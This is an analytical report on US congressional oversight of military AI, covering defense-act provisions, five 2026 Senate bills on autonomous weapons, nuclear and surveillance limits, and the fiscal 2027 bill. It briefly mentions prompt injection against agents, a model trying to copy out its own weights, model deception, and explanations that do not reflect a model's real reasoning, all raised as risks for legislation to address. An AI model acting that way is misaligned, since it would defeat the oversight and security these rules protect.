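| 1512 | Report on AI security practices | August 31, 2026 | Unclear; no duty to publish |
| 1513 | Update Congress on security rules for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 | Unclear; no duty to publish |

**Assessing models.** AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) puts the department's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the model assessment team. The team's framework must include performance standards, test procedures and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI. The team must also design a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models in military activities. That process could become an internal form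 of use authorization, but Congress let the department decide which uses need approval and on what grounds to refuse it.

The secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each stage. Basumallik and colleagues praised this requirement but questioned the schedule, because companies release new frontier models many times a year and the department has until 2028 to assess the ones it uses. They also noticed a gap in the definition of a major AI system, which requires at least 500 users a year. A model that a small planning cell uses for its most sensitive work could have too few users to qualify.

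The threshold is practical because the department has so many AI tools that a team assessing every one would have little time for those that thousands of people rely on. But the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake could do.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the AI Futures Steering Committee, which must prepare the department for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today. These include artificial general intelligence, which the act doesn't define but which usually means AI able to match people at most kinds of intellectual work. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee's strategy must cover ways to preserve "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and commanders' ability to override an AI system.

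Basumallik and colleagues found no public material as of June 30 showing whether the committee existed. The department does not have to announce that it has created the committee. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee. The committee will exist until the end of 2027, so lawmakers will have 11 months after the report to press for changes.

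**Security.** The security rules apply to AI that the department buys and to the contractors that develop or host it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires contractors to protect model weights, among other material. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, argued that such requirements give suppliers a commercial reason to design secure systems from the start.

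Section 1513 is not a custody rule of the kind that Congress passed in 1946. It concerns how well contractors guard a model, and it does not determine which part of the government may hold the weights or who can order their transfer. Nor does it set a date for finishing the security framework. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of tighter security against the cost of slowing AI development. He has already given some idea of how he might strike that balance. In his January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.)

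A separate provision, AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), requires the department's own security policy to address threats such as tampering with a model or hiding instructions in a document so that a model reading it will follow them.

Congress set no penalty for missing any of these deadlines, but it did limit funds for a related program, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the limit lasts until the secretary provides a framework for guiding the program's investments and measuring their progress.

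### A strike list drafted by a language model

Suppose that during a publicly acknowledged war, a frontier model reads a night's surveillance reports and drafts a ranked list of 60 buildings to bomb. Targeting officers check the list and approve 45 of the buildings. A commander orders the strikes, and pilots carry them out.

| Law | Must the department tell Congress? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military operations (130f) | No | The strikes target buildings, and they are neither self-defense nor a rescue |
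| Sensitive cyber operations (395) | No | Bombing a building is not a cyber operation |
| Cyber weapons (396) | No | Nobody uses the model as a weapon against a computer |
| Changes to Directive 3000.09 | No | The directive has not changed |
| Yearly report on autonomous weapons | No | Officers chose the targets, so no autonomous weapon was involved |
| Waivers under Directive 3000.09 | No | The strikes needed no senior review, so there was nothing to waive |
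| Assessment of AI models (1533) | Possibly, by 2028 | A widely used system would need an assessment, but the briefing would be about the assessments and not the strikes |

The War Powers Resolution would not help either, because it requires the president to report the start of a war but not to describe the software his forces use to fight it.

If one building in the example were the home of a particular enemy general and the strike were meant to kill him, the defense committees would have to receive written notice within 48 hours. Even then, the notice would not have to mention the model. Similarly, Section 130f required notice of the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, but not of Claude's reported role in it.

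If the model instead wrote a program that the military used to disable an enemy's radar network, the program would probably count as a cyber weapon. The committees would receive the results of its legal review and a notice of its use, so they could learn more about code that a model wrote than about its list of buildings to destroy.

Removing the officers would have the largest effect on reporting. If the software sent its targets straight to armed drones, the drones would be part of an autonomous weapon system. The department would need senior approval or a waiver, and would have to include either one in the yearly report if the weapon were lethal. The system stays out of the report if an officer spends 20 seconds checking each building, because no law sets a minimum amount of checking.

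The Pentagon can reasonably defend this result. Human analysts have always drafted target lists without notice to Congress, and the same law of war applies to a list that a model drafts. Commanders remain accountable for the strikes. In a large air campaign, a notice for every list would overwhelm the committees' staff. Lawmakers who want to know how the department chooses targets can hold a hearing, ask for a briefing or withhold funds.

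Those powers are more useful to lawmakers who already know what to ask about. The defense committees may have learned about the military's use of Claude in classified briefings, but the Congressional Research Service had to rely on news reports to describe Claude's part in the Maduro raid. Unlike an extra analyst, a model can also produce targets much faster than people can check them, so an officer's approval may mean less even though the legal position is the same.

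### Has Congress legislated on AI models?

On April 21, 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Two weeks earlier, it had published its list of the AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. The two publications can be reconciled, although they seem to conflict.

Most of the existing provisions regulate how contractors protect AI systems or require the department to write policies, set up committees and design tests. Section 1533 comes close to legislating on reliability because it requires performance standards, but the department will write those standards and they are not due until June 2027. No provision sets the accuracy a model needs before officers may use it to choose targets, and none forbids a particular military use of an American company's model.

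Taken literally, though, the statement is too broad. Section 1532 of the same act prohibits the department from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and from other developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That is a law about the department's use of AI models, and the secretary can waive it case by case for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban is based on where a model comes from, so it applies to an officer who uses DeepSeek to summarize a supply report but not to one who uses an American model to propose a list of buildings to bomb.

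Intelligence agencies are subject to slightly more rules. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for publicly available AI models that they run in classified settings, and the standards must account for safety and lawfulness. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, these rules don't apply outside the intelligence community. They probably apply to the National Security Agency, which belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, but not to an Air Force targeting cell.

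The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could go further by writing the requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law, requiring notice of how the department uses autonomous weapons or AI models, or denying money for uses that Congress considers too risky given the current state of the technology.

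## The AI Guardrails Act and the other Senate bills of 2026

Senators had begun writing such limits before the Congressional Research Service made its suggestions in April 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, less than three weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Democrats introduced four more bills in June.

If Congress banned a particular use, a contract for "any lawful use" would stop covering it without any negotiation, and no company would have to defend its own clause prohibiting that use.

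### Slotkin's three bans

The bill, S. 4113, is a few pages long. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement without legal force, that the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. It then prohibits the Defense Department from using AI in three ways.

First, the department could not use AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". "Execution" most naturally means the steps after someone has decided to launch. On that reading, a model could still interpret missile warnings, propose targets or advise the president to retaliate. In its one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office describes a broader aim, which is to leave the launch decision solely with the commander in chief.

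Second, the department could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". This rule would protect foreign visitors as well as citizens, but not Americans abroad. It would bind the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, but not the FBI. Even with a legal basis, the department could not use AI "solely" to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as a protest, but it could claim a second purpose. The clause has no exception for emergencies, so a military rescue team that used AI to find hurricane survivors by locating their phones might need a legal basis for each one.

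The third ban covers lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill does not require a person to approve each strike, although the press release from Sen. Elissa Slotkin's office, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), promised a ban on killing "without human authorization", which sounds like such a requirement. The bill borrows the standard in Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon choose and attack targets within limits that a commander has set, and adds only the word "supervision".

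The bill's next sentence, which may matter more, would require all other AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023". President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June. If the bill became law, the department could add to the 2023 rules but could not drop any of them. The bill would also preserve the directive's weak points, including the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review.

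### The waiver

Slotkin's bill allows a waiver only for the ban on autonomous lethal force. The secretary could not waive the nuclear or monitoring bans.

| | Waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Waiver under the AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it sets aside | The senior review | The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
| Who signs | Deputy secretary of defense | Secretary of defense, who cannot delegate it |
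| Test | "Urgent military need" | Extraordinary national security circumstances, and an error rate no worse than that of trained human operators |
| Length | No limit | Up to one year, renewable for up to a year |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days | Within 5 days |

If the secretary had signed such a waiver on the first day of the war with Iran, Congress would have been notified within the first week, though the weapon could already have been in use. The notice would have to give the reasons for the waiver, the time and area of intended use, the test results and the expected duration. It would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each needs a new certification.

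The test on errors is stricter than anything in the directive, but it is hard to apply. The secretary must certify that the system is no more likely than trained operators to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" under equivalent conditions, which requires measuring the human error rate. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), by retired Army general Eric Wesley and defense technology executive Aaron Poynton, offers one comparison. A former head of Army Futures Command recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready if he told friend from foe on 80 percent of vehicle flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. But flash cards contain no smoke or decoys, and an accuracy score from one theater may not carry over to another. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analyzing images, was first trained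 on Middle Eastern data and did poorly in Ukraine until it received new satellite images, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

The test also measures obedience rather than harm to civilians. If a commander mistakes a school for a barracks and a drone destroys it, the result still matches the commander's intent.

The bill requires notice of waivers for a weapon's "formal development" as well as its fielding. At the start of development there is no finished weapon to test, so the secretary would have no error rate to certify. It is also unclear why development would need a waiver, since the ban applies only to the use of lethal force.

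A defense secretary might never need an exception to the ban, because it applies only when human judgment falls below "appropriate" levels, and the department decides what is appropriate. If its lawyers concluded that a commander's order at the start of a mission was enough human judgment for a certain drone, using that drone would not break the ban.

### Four other bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4, and his partner in the House was Representative Suhas Subramanyam (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). On June 8, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The same day, Senators Chris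 Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which LegiScan's *US SB4707* (2026) lists as S. 4707.

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Kelly | Schiff | Coons-Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | S. 4113 | S. 4656 | S. 4682 | S. 4697 | S. 4707 |
| Nuclear ban | Launch or detonation | Choosing targets, launch or detonation | None | Removing a human from the chain of decision | The decision to launch |
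| Monitoring ban | Unless there is an individualized legal basis | Analysis of Americans at home, with exceptions | None | Location tracking without a court order, bought data and more | Without a warrant, except as the law allows |
| Autonomous weapons ban | Lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Most types | Fielding without certification | Fielding without review | Lethal force without appropriate human judgment |
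| Waiver | Secretary, one year | None, but Congress can approve a weapon | None | None | For updated legal reviews only |
| Notice to Congress | 5 days after a waiver | 15 days before a new category of use; 30 days before fielding an exempt weapon | Reports every six months | Reports every six months | 30 days before using an unmonitored weapon; yearly report |
| Testing | Needed for a waiver | Before approval | Independent certification | Before fielding, then continuing | Before fielding; new review after three years |
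| Records | None | Logs for audits | Targeting data, operators' actions, incidents | Targeting data, operators' actions, incidents | System data after testing |
| Penalty | None | None | None | None, but noncompliant weapons must stop | None |

Gillibrand's bill deals most directly with a frontier model that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon. It classifies "target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use, along with certain cyber operations and domestic analysis. Before deployment, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system, reviewed its legality and set up logs. The armed services committees would receive notice 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances.

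This duty applies to the first deployment of a "category" of use, so one notice could cover every later model that recommends targets. The department could also argue that the first deployment has already happened. Gillibrand has separately demanded an investigation into whether AI helped select the girls' school in Iran that a missile hit, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026).

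Gillibrand's bill would also ban most autonomous weapons. The exceptions include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles. The department could field any other type only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. This use authorization avoids the problem in *INS v. Chadha* because the resolution goes to the president. The bill limits Senate debate on such a resolution to ten hours, but gives House members no similar way to force a vote.

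Companies that supply frontier models would have 72 hours to report tampering with training data or theft of model weights, including a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. They would have seven days to report dangerous behavior such as deception, and the department would then have seven days to tell the committees. Other bills pending in December 2026 focus on the companies that build frontier models, whereas the five Senate bills would mainly regulate the department that uses them. The news outlet Transformer described three main proposals among these other bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

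Kelly's bill relies on testing and contains no nuclear or surveillance clause. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's weapons testing, would have to certify any weapon that can attack without human supervision. Testers would try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and would repeat the tests after each significant software update, so a weapon that used a frontier model might need new tests several times a year. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut the testing office by two-thirds.

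Kelly's proposal would also create a repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting, that includes cases in which a system picked the wrong target but nobody fired. No current reporting law covers such near misses.

Schiff's HALO Act would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law and hold one commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, however much AI contributed. It would require a review of defensive weapons over densely populated areas, which the directive exempts. About a year after enactment, the department would have to stop using any covered weapon it could not certify, the toughest consequence in the five bills. But another section would require reports justifying the "continued fielding" of noncompliant weapons, which suggests that some would stay in use. The bill also exempts systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, so it probably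 would not cover a model that only drafts target lists.

The Coons and Reed bill would make it the department's policy to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. It would replace the directive's three reviewing officials with one under secretary, who would verify each weapon and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before it is fielded. Emil Michael held that under secretary post during the dispute with Anthropic. Each approval would expire after three years, whereas the directive requires a new review only after a substantial change.

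The bill's most unusual clause would let the secretary exempt a weapon that nobody monitors continuously from the oversight rules after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the defense committees, and the exemption would fail if any of them objected within 30 days. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), oversight would last "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", but the bill sets no figure. The objection clause is a legislative veto by a single committee, which is almost certainly unenforceable under *Chadha*. A president could sign the bill and treat an objection as advice, though the committees would still receive the notice.

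The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its defense bill in June.

### Human judgment or five seconds

Slotkin, Coons and Reed all use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Coons-Reed bill seems to define it by sorting weapons into two levels, but these describe the risk if a weapon fails and don't specify what an operator must do. Kelly instead uses "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise a weapon and stop it "when appropriate given system design". A weapon that can't be stopped in flight might therefore comply because its designers left out that ability.

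The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a more definite rule. In a June 3 letter to the armed services committees, ARI (2026) and two other groups asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target, "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". ARI's April report had proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Systems that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles would be exempt, and commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress.

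The five-second figure comes mainly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. At the upper end, a study of combat identification found that position updates ten seconds old made soldiers noticeably worse at telling friend from foe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls five seconds a floor that commanders could raise.

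The rule would be easy to check in a system's logs and would take little time to follow. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* reported that the United States used AI-powered targeting tools to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Five seconds for each of 1,000 targets adds up to about 83 minutes.

A minimum review time would also do little for most strikes on buildings. An officer can look at a recommendation for five seconds, or 20, without learning who is inside. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, the officer may need evidence that is not on the screen. ARI's main example also suggests that a minimum time is not enough. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The battery's operator had less than ten seconds to act, which ARI says was too little for a trained operator to override the system. ARI concedes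 that a five-second minimum might not have prevented the accident, and treats time as a first condition, with training and better displays also needed.

Wesley and Poynton reject the idea that human judgment belongs in the last few seconds before an attack. They imagine a commander who authorizes a weapon to hunt enemy armor for one hour in a defined area, under set rules and with a way to abort. They ask what a second person who has been awake for 18 hours adds by clicking "approve", and say the click may "become a ritual". They would require the strictest human review for weapons that hunt people or operate in cities. Their argument is good when the targets are tanks in open country, where the commander's advance decision settles most of the important questions, but weaker where civilians may enter the area after the order.

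A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 9729, would for five years require the military to check targets against a second source not generated by AI alone, according to Small Wars Journal. Unlike a time limit, this requirement would address the quality of the evidence.

### Data the government has bought

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called federal agencies' purchase of data without a warrant a gap in the law. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes him as writing that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is "only because the law has not yet caught up".

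Slotkin's monitoring clause applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so it appears to cover purchased records. How much monitoring it would prevent depends on what counts as an "individualized, articulable legal basis", which the bill does not define. The phrase resembles the test for a police stop, which requires specific and articulable facts about a particular person. But the bill requires a legal basis rather than facts, and a Pentagon lawyer might find one in a general authority to protect military bases.

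Suppose the department buys location records for a million phones and asks a model to find people who often park near Air Force bases. On a broad reading, the first query breaks the law because the model profiles a million people without an individual reason for any of them. On a narrow reading, the department monitors nobody until an analyst picks a name from the results, and the results then count as the individual reason. The narrow reading would permit nearly everything Amodei was worried about.

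The Pentagon has given some reason to expect the narrow reading. It maintains that the law already bars mass surveillance. A Just Security analysis, which beSpacific reposted as *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argued that such assurances assume records bought from data brokers are not surveillance. Just Security also noted that in 2025 Trump sent more than 8,000 troops to six American cities to police protests.

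The other bills draw the line in different places:

- Gillibrand lists the forbidden steps, such as matching a person's identity across datasets, mapping habits or assigning a threat score. That wording reaches the first query. She allows AI for cybersecurity and for specific, credible threats to military personnel or bases. A further clause bars analyzing bought data mainly to get around "otherwise applicable" legal protections, which would add little where no protection applies to bought data.
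- Schiff requires a court order or other legal mandate for tracking location and bars using AI to obtain Americans' personal data from brokers. But his exceptions remove "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from these bans, and a surveillance model is not a weapon. His defenders could answer that the same bans expressly cover intelligence analysis.
- Coons and Reed demand a warrant based on probable cause, then exempt "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying the data is lawful, the exemption may cover analyzing it too.

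Slotkin's wording is a reasonable compromise only if Congress defines it. Congress could settle the main question by adding one sentence stating that a search across many people's records counts as monitoring each of them. Slotkin's bill has no exceptions for rescue work or for protecting bases, so Congress would then also have to decide on those.

### The objections

Some critics see the bills as existing policy written into law. Becca Wasser, a defense analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said in Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* that Gillibrand's bill was codifying "long-standing norms", though she thought it might check the Pentagon's full embrace of AI. Much of the Senate text comes from Directive 3000.09, but the department can change a directive without a congressional vote. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights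 Watch interpreted Defense Secretary Hegseth's January AI memo as apparently dropping the human-judgment requirement, though the directive stayed in force. A statute would stop a secretary from removing the standard but not from interpreting it loosely.

Others think the exceptions are broad enough to defeat the bans. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Responsible Statecraft that the undefined word "appropriate" could make Slotkin's bill meaningless. He also doubted Gillibrand's approval process, since an official such as Michael could sign off on the riskiest uses. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in both bills "very strict", but conceded that a determined department would find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred Gillibrand's requirement for a congressional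 vote to waivers that depend only on executive findings and reports. Chappell's argument is stronger on autonomous weapons, because a secretary who wants a waiver also judges whether he has met the test for it.

A vote takes time, which strengthens the objection about China. Wesley and Poynton warn that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States adopts, writing that "unilateral restraint is not arms control". Coons and Reed accept part of this argument. Their summary, the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), warns that China and Russia are adding AI to their forces at an accelerating pace. The objection is weak against Slotkin's bill, which would leave the military free to build autonomous weapons and use them under a commander's limits. Gillibrand's bill could cause a real delay if a war suddenly required a weapon outside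 its exceptions. Her supporters can reply that the department could ask for approval before a war starts, and that missile defenses would not need it.

Enforcement is the hardest problem. None of the five bills creates a fine, a crime or a right to sue, and none withholds money. González asked what the point was if violators faced only a reprimand. People the department monitored would rarely know it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications.

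Some provisions would help insiders expose violations. Schiff's bill would update whistleblower protections for people who work with military AI, and both his bill and Kelly's would require records detailed enough to review an attack afterwards. Under Kelly's bill, the testing director could refuse to certify a weapon, but the director works for the secretary. Coons's bill does not attach conditions to the department's money, though he is well placed to do so as the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee.

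Companies could enforce a ban by refusing to supply a model for a use that Congress had made illegal, but they would first have to find out about the use. Anthropic could not see what the department was doing with Claude.

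## Military AI in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Senators who want limits on military AI have a better chance of passing them in the annual defense act than in standalone bills. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into S. 4784, its version of the fiscal 2027 act. The committee approved S. 4784 by 18 votes to 9, compared with 26 to 1 for the previous year's act. The House passed a different version, H.R. 8800, in July.

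As of December 8, negotiators did not appear to have published a compromise between the two versions, so it was still unclear whether the final bill would include the Senate's AI limits.

### What the Senate committee wrote

Sections 1641 to 1655 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) deal with AI, and many concern expanding its use. Section 1641, for example, is about an "ecosystem" for using AI agents "at scale and speed". Several others relate to the control of frontier models, as does section 1634, in the bill's cybersecurity part.

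| Section | Subject | Relevance to frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1634 | Insider threats at large AI contractors | An employee could steal or alter a model before the military receives it |
| 1642 | Security standards for the department's AI agents | An agent may follow instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document |
| 1646 | Alternative models on the department's generative AI platform | With more suppliers, each company has less power to insist on its own terms |
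| 1649 | AI's effect on troops' skills | Officers who stop doing a task themselves may miss a model's mistakes |
| 1652 | A "functional bill of materials" for AI | A list of components could show which model a contractor has built into a tool |
| 1654 | Biosecurity requirements for buying certain AI models | The department could not bargain away a purchasing condition that Congress had set |

Under Section 1654, Congress requires certain terms in the contract a company signs. Lawmakers could use the same method for surveillance or targeting.

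The limits on force are mainly in section 1647, on autonomous weapons policy and buying AI, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force. The committee's provisions cover human judgment, supervision and shut-off features, records of targeting logic, testing, a repository of incidents, nuclear launches and domestic monitoring. Senator Mark Kelly added the language on "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) described it in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

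Judgment and responsibility are separate requirements. If a commander sent 30 drones to hunt armored vehicles in a ten-kilometer square for an hour, lawyers applying a judgment standard would have to decide whether choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target gave the commander enough control. If a drone hit a bus, a responsibility standard would require investigators to decide who was accountable. That is easier to decide, because the department can name the responsible officer in advance. But an officer can be responsible for a choice that nobody examined, so a responsibility standard alone would not make anyone examine targets more carefully.

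An operator needs a radio link to use a shut-off feature on a drone in flight, and an enemy can jam that link or try to take it over. Designers must therefore choose whether a drone that loses contact aborts its mission, which makes it easy to defeat, or continues, which means it cannot be recalled. Kelly's original bill largely left that choice to them. Time and area limits built into the weapon would work without a link, and Directive 3000.09 already requires something close to such limits.

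Targeting records would help investigators after a mistake. If the unit used a frontier model, investigators would need to know which version it ran, what instructions and intelligence the model received, what the model recommended and what the operator did next. The model's written explanation of its recommendation would not be enough, because such explanations do not always reflect what influenced the answer.

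A ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons would require little change from the Pentagon. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress adopted a non-binding policy on AI and nuclear safeguards a month later.

The exceptions will probably determine how much effect the final act has. Coons and Reed's own bill had broad exceptions for domestic monitoring and for weapons that nobody monitors continuously. It is also unclear whether "use of force" in section 1653 covers software that recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software, so a broader definition would include the way the military is most likely to use a frontier model in an attack.

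### The incident repository

In the aviation system that Kelly took as his model, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. NASA removes names before analyzing the reports and has no power over pilots' careers. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's license, generally imposes no penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report.

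Near misses, which Kelly's bill also covered, would be the most useful part of the repository, since they are likely to be far more common than wrongful strikes and show the same faults. If several commands use one model, a targeting cell in the Middle East could watch for a mistake that an analyst caught in Korea.

A military repository would be harder to run. An officer who reports a near miss may be admitting a mistake to the organization that decides on promotions, and much of the detail would be secret. Officers also have to notice their mistakes, and those who approve a model's suggestions quickly will notice fewer. Congress could reduce the career risk by protecting people who report and giving the repository to an office outside the chain of command. Noticing mistakes depends on how much time and training operators have.

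### The test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is well suited to do much of the checking. Kelly's bill would have made it responsible for certifying unsupervised weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. The director works for the secretary of defense but also reports to Congress, and a major weapon program cannot move to full production until the director has reported on its tests.

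In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. According to Liang, the Pentagon then proposed a fiscal 2027 budget that would cut the office by two-thirds. The department defended the 2025 reorganization as a way to remove work that duplicated the services' own testing and to field weapons faster. Its argument about speed is reasonable, since a drone maker may change its software every few weeks and a full operational test takes months to plan.

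But the Senate committee wants more testing of the systems that change fastest. A small office that had to retest a weapon after each model update would either approve updates on too little evidence or delay the weapons, and a defense secretary who wanted the weapons could blame the law for the delay. Congress can avoid this by rejecting the cut to the testing office, but it would do that in the spending bill, which a different committee writes.

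### If the department does not comply

About 20 sections of S. 4784 have headings that announce a limit on funds, but none of the 15 AI sections does. Two of the limits restrict travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held during the dispute with Anthropic, and two restrict travel money for Hegseth's office. Section 1533 sets a "further" limit on funds until the department produces an independent analysis of space-based missile defense, so last year's limit apparently did not produce one that satisfied the committee.

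The committee wrote much tighter rules for troop reductions elsewhere in the bill. Section 1222 would bar the department from spending money on certain cuts to American troops in Europe until 90 days after the secretary and the head of European Command had each independently certified them. Section 1209 would require an assessment for Congress at least 120 days before any reduction of forces in a NATO country, unless the president needs those forces for an immediate use of force and has sent Congress a war powers report.

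A similar rule for AI could hold back money for a weapon until the secretary and the testing director had each certified the weapon. The director still works for the secretary, but a written refusal by the director to certify would be hard to hide from Congress.

Appropriators use an even simpler method, which is to make spending conditional on notice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft stopgap funding bill, would let the Energy Department use a special spending authority for certain nuclear weapons facilities only if two officials notified the appropriations committees three days before each use. The reporting laws on military operations and autonomous weapons do not block spending when a report is missing.

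### The House bill

The House passed H.R. 8800 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its AI provisions include a section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating the department's policy on autonomy.

Both subjects fit what the administration was already doing. Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release, and Trump's June memorandum ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09. There is a good case for speed, because a year-old model may be much worse than the current one at finding errors in a plan or defending a network, and an adversary can buy access to the newer one.

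The two chambers would have to reconcile several things:

- **Speed and testing.** Negotiators would have to decide whether a new model can go into use before anyone has tested it for a particular military task. They could allow quick deployment for office work and require tests for targeting, but someone must then police the boundary between the two.
- **Statute and directive.** Negotiators would have to choose between telling the department to update its own policy and writing the human-judgment standard into law.
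- **Hegseth's travel money.** The Senate committee would withhold most of it until he hands over strike videos and investigations, and the House committee's bill has no matching cut.

The House vote did little to help supporters of the Senate's AI sections. House Republicans passed the bill with few Democratic votes, so they did not need to offer concessions on AI. Democrats had more influence in the Senate, where ending debate takes 60 votes. On July 14 an attempt to take up S. 4784 failed, 50 to 46, which also meant that senators could not amend or endorse the AI sections on the floor that month.

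Relations between lawmakers and the Pentagon were already poor. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements and frustration. The Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" in the act in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The think tank is close to the Democrats, so its support was unlikely to persuade many Republicans.

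### Two plans for a robotics command

Section 917 of the Senate bill would establish a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The committee reported the bill in June, about three months before Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command.

| | Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Senate Armed Services Committee | Defense Secretary Hegseth |
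| Legal basis | A section of the defense act | New legislation, or powers the secretary delegates |
| Status in early December | Not yet law | Planning; the November 30 memo aims for a start by October 1, 2027 |

Negotiators could merge the plans by passing section 917 under the Pentagon's name. Congress has created commands by statute before, including those for special operations and cyber warfare, and later used those laws to define their duties.

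The command's legal basis also affects AI policy. If Congress creates the command, it can require the commander to keep targeting records, report incidents or send the committees a yearly list of the models in use. If Hegseth assembles it by delegating existing powers, a later secretary can reorganize it the same way, and Congress would have to add such duties afterwards. Either way, putting drone units from every service under one commander could make rules easier to apply, because one office would approve the software, train the operators and answer the committees' questions.

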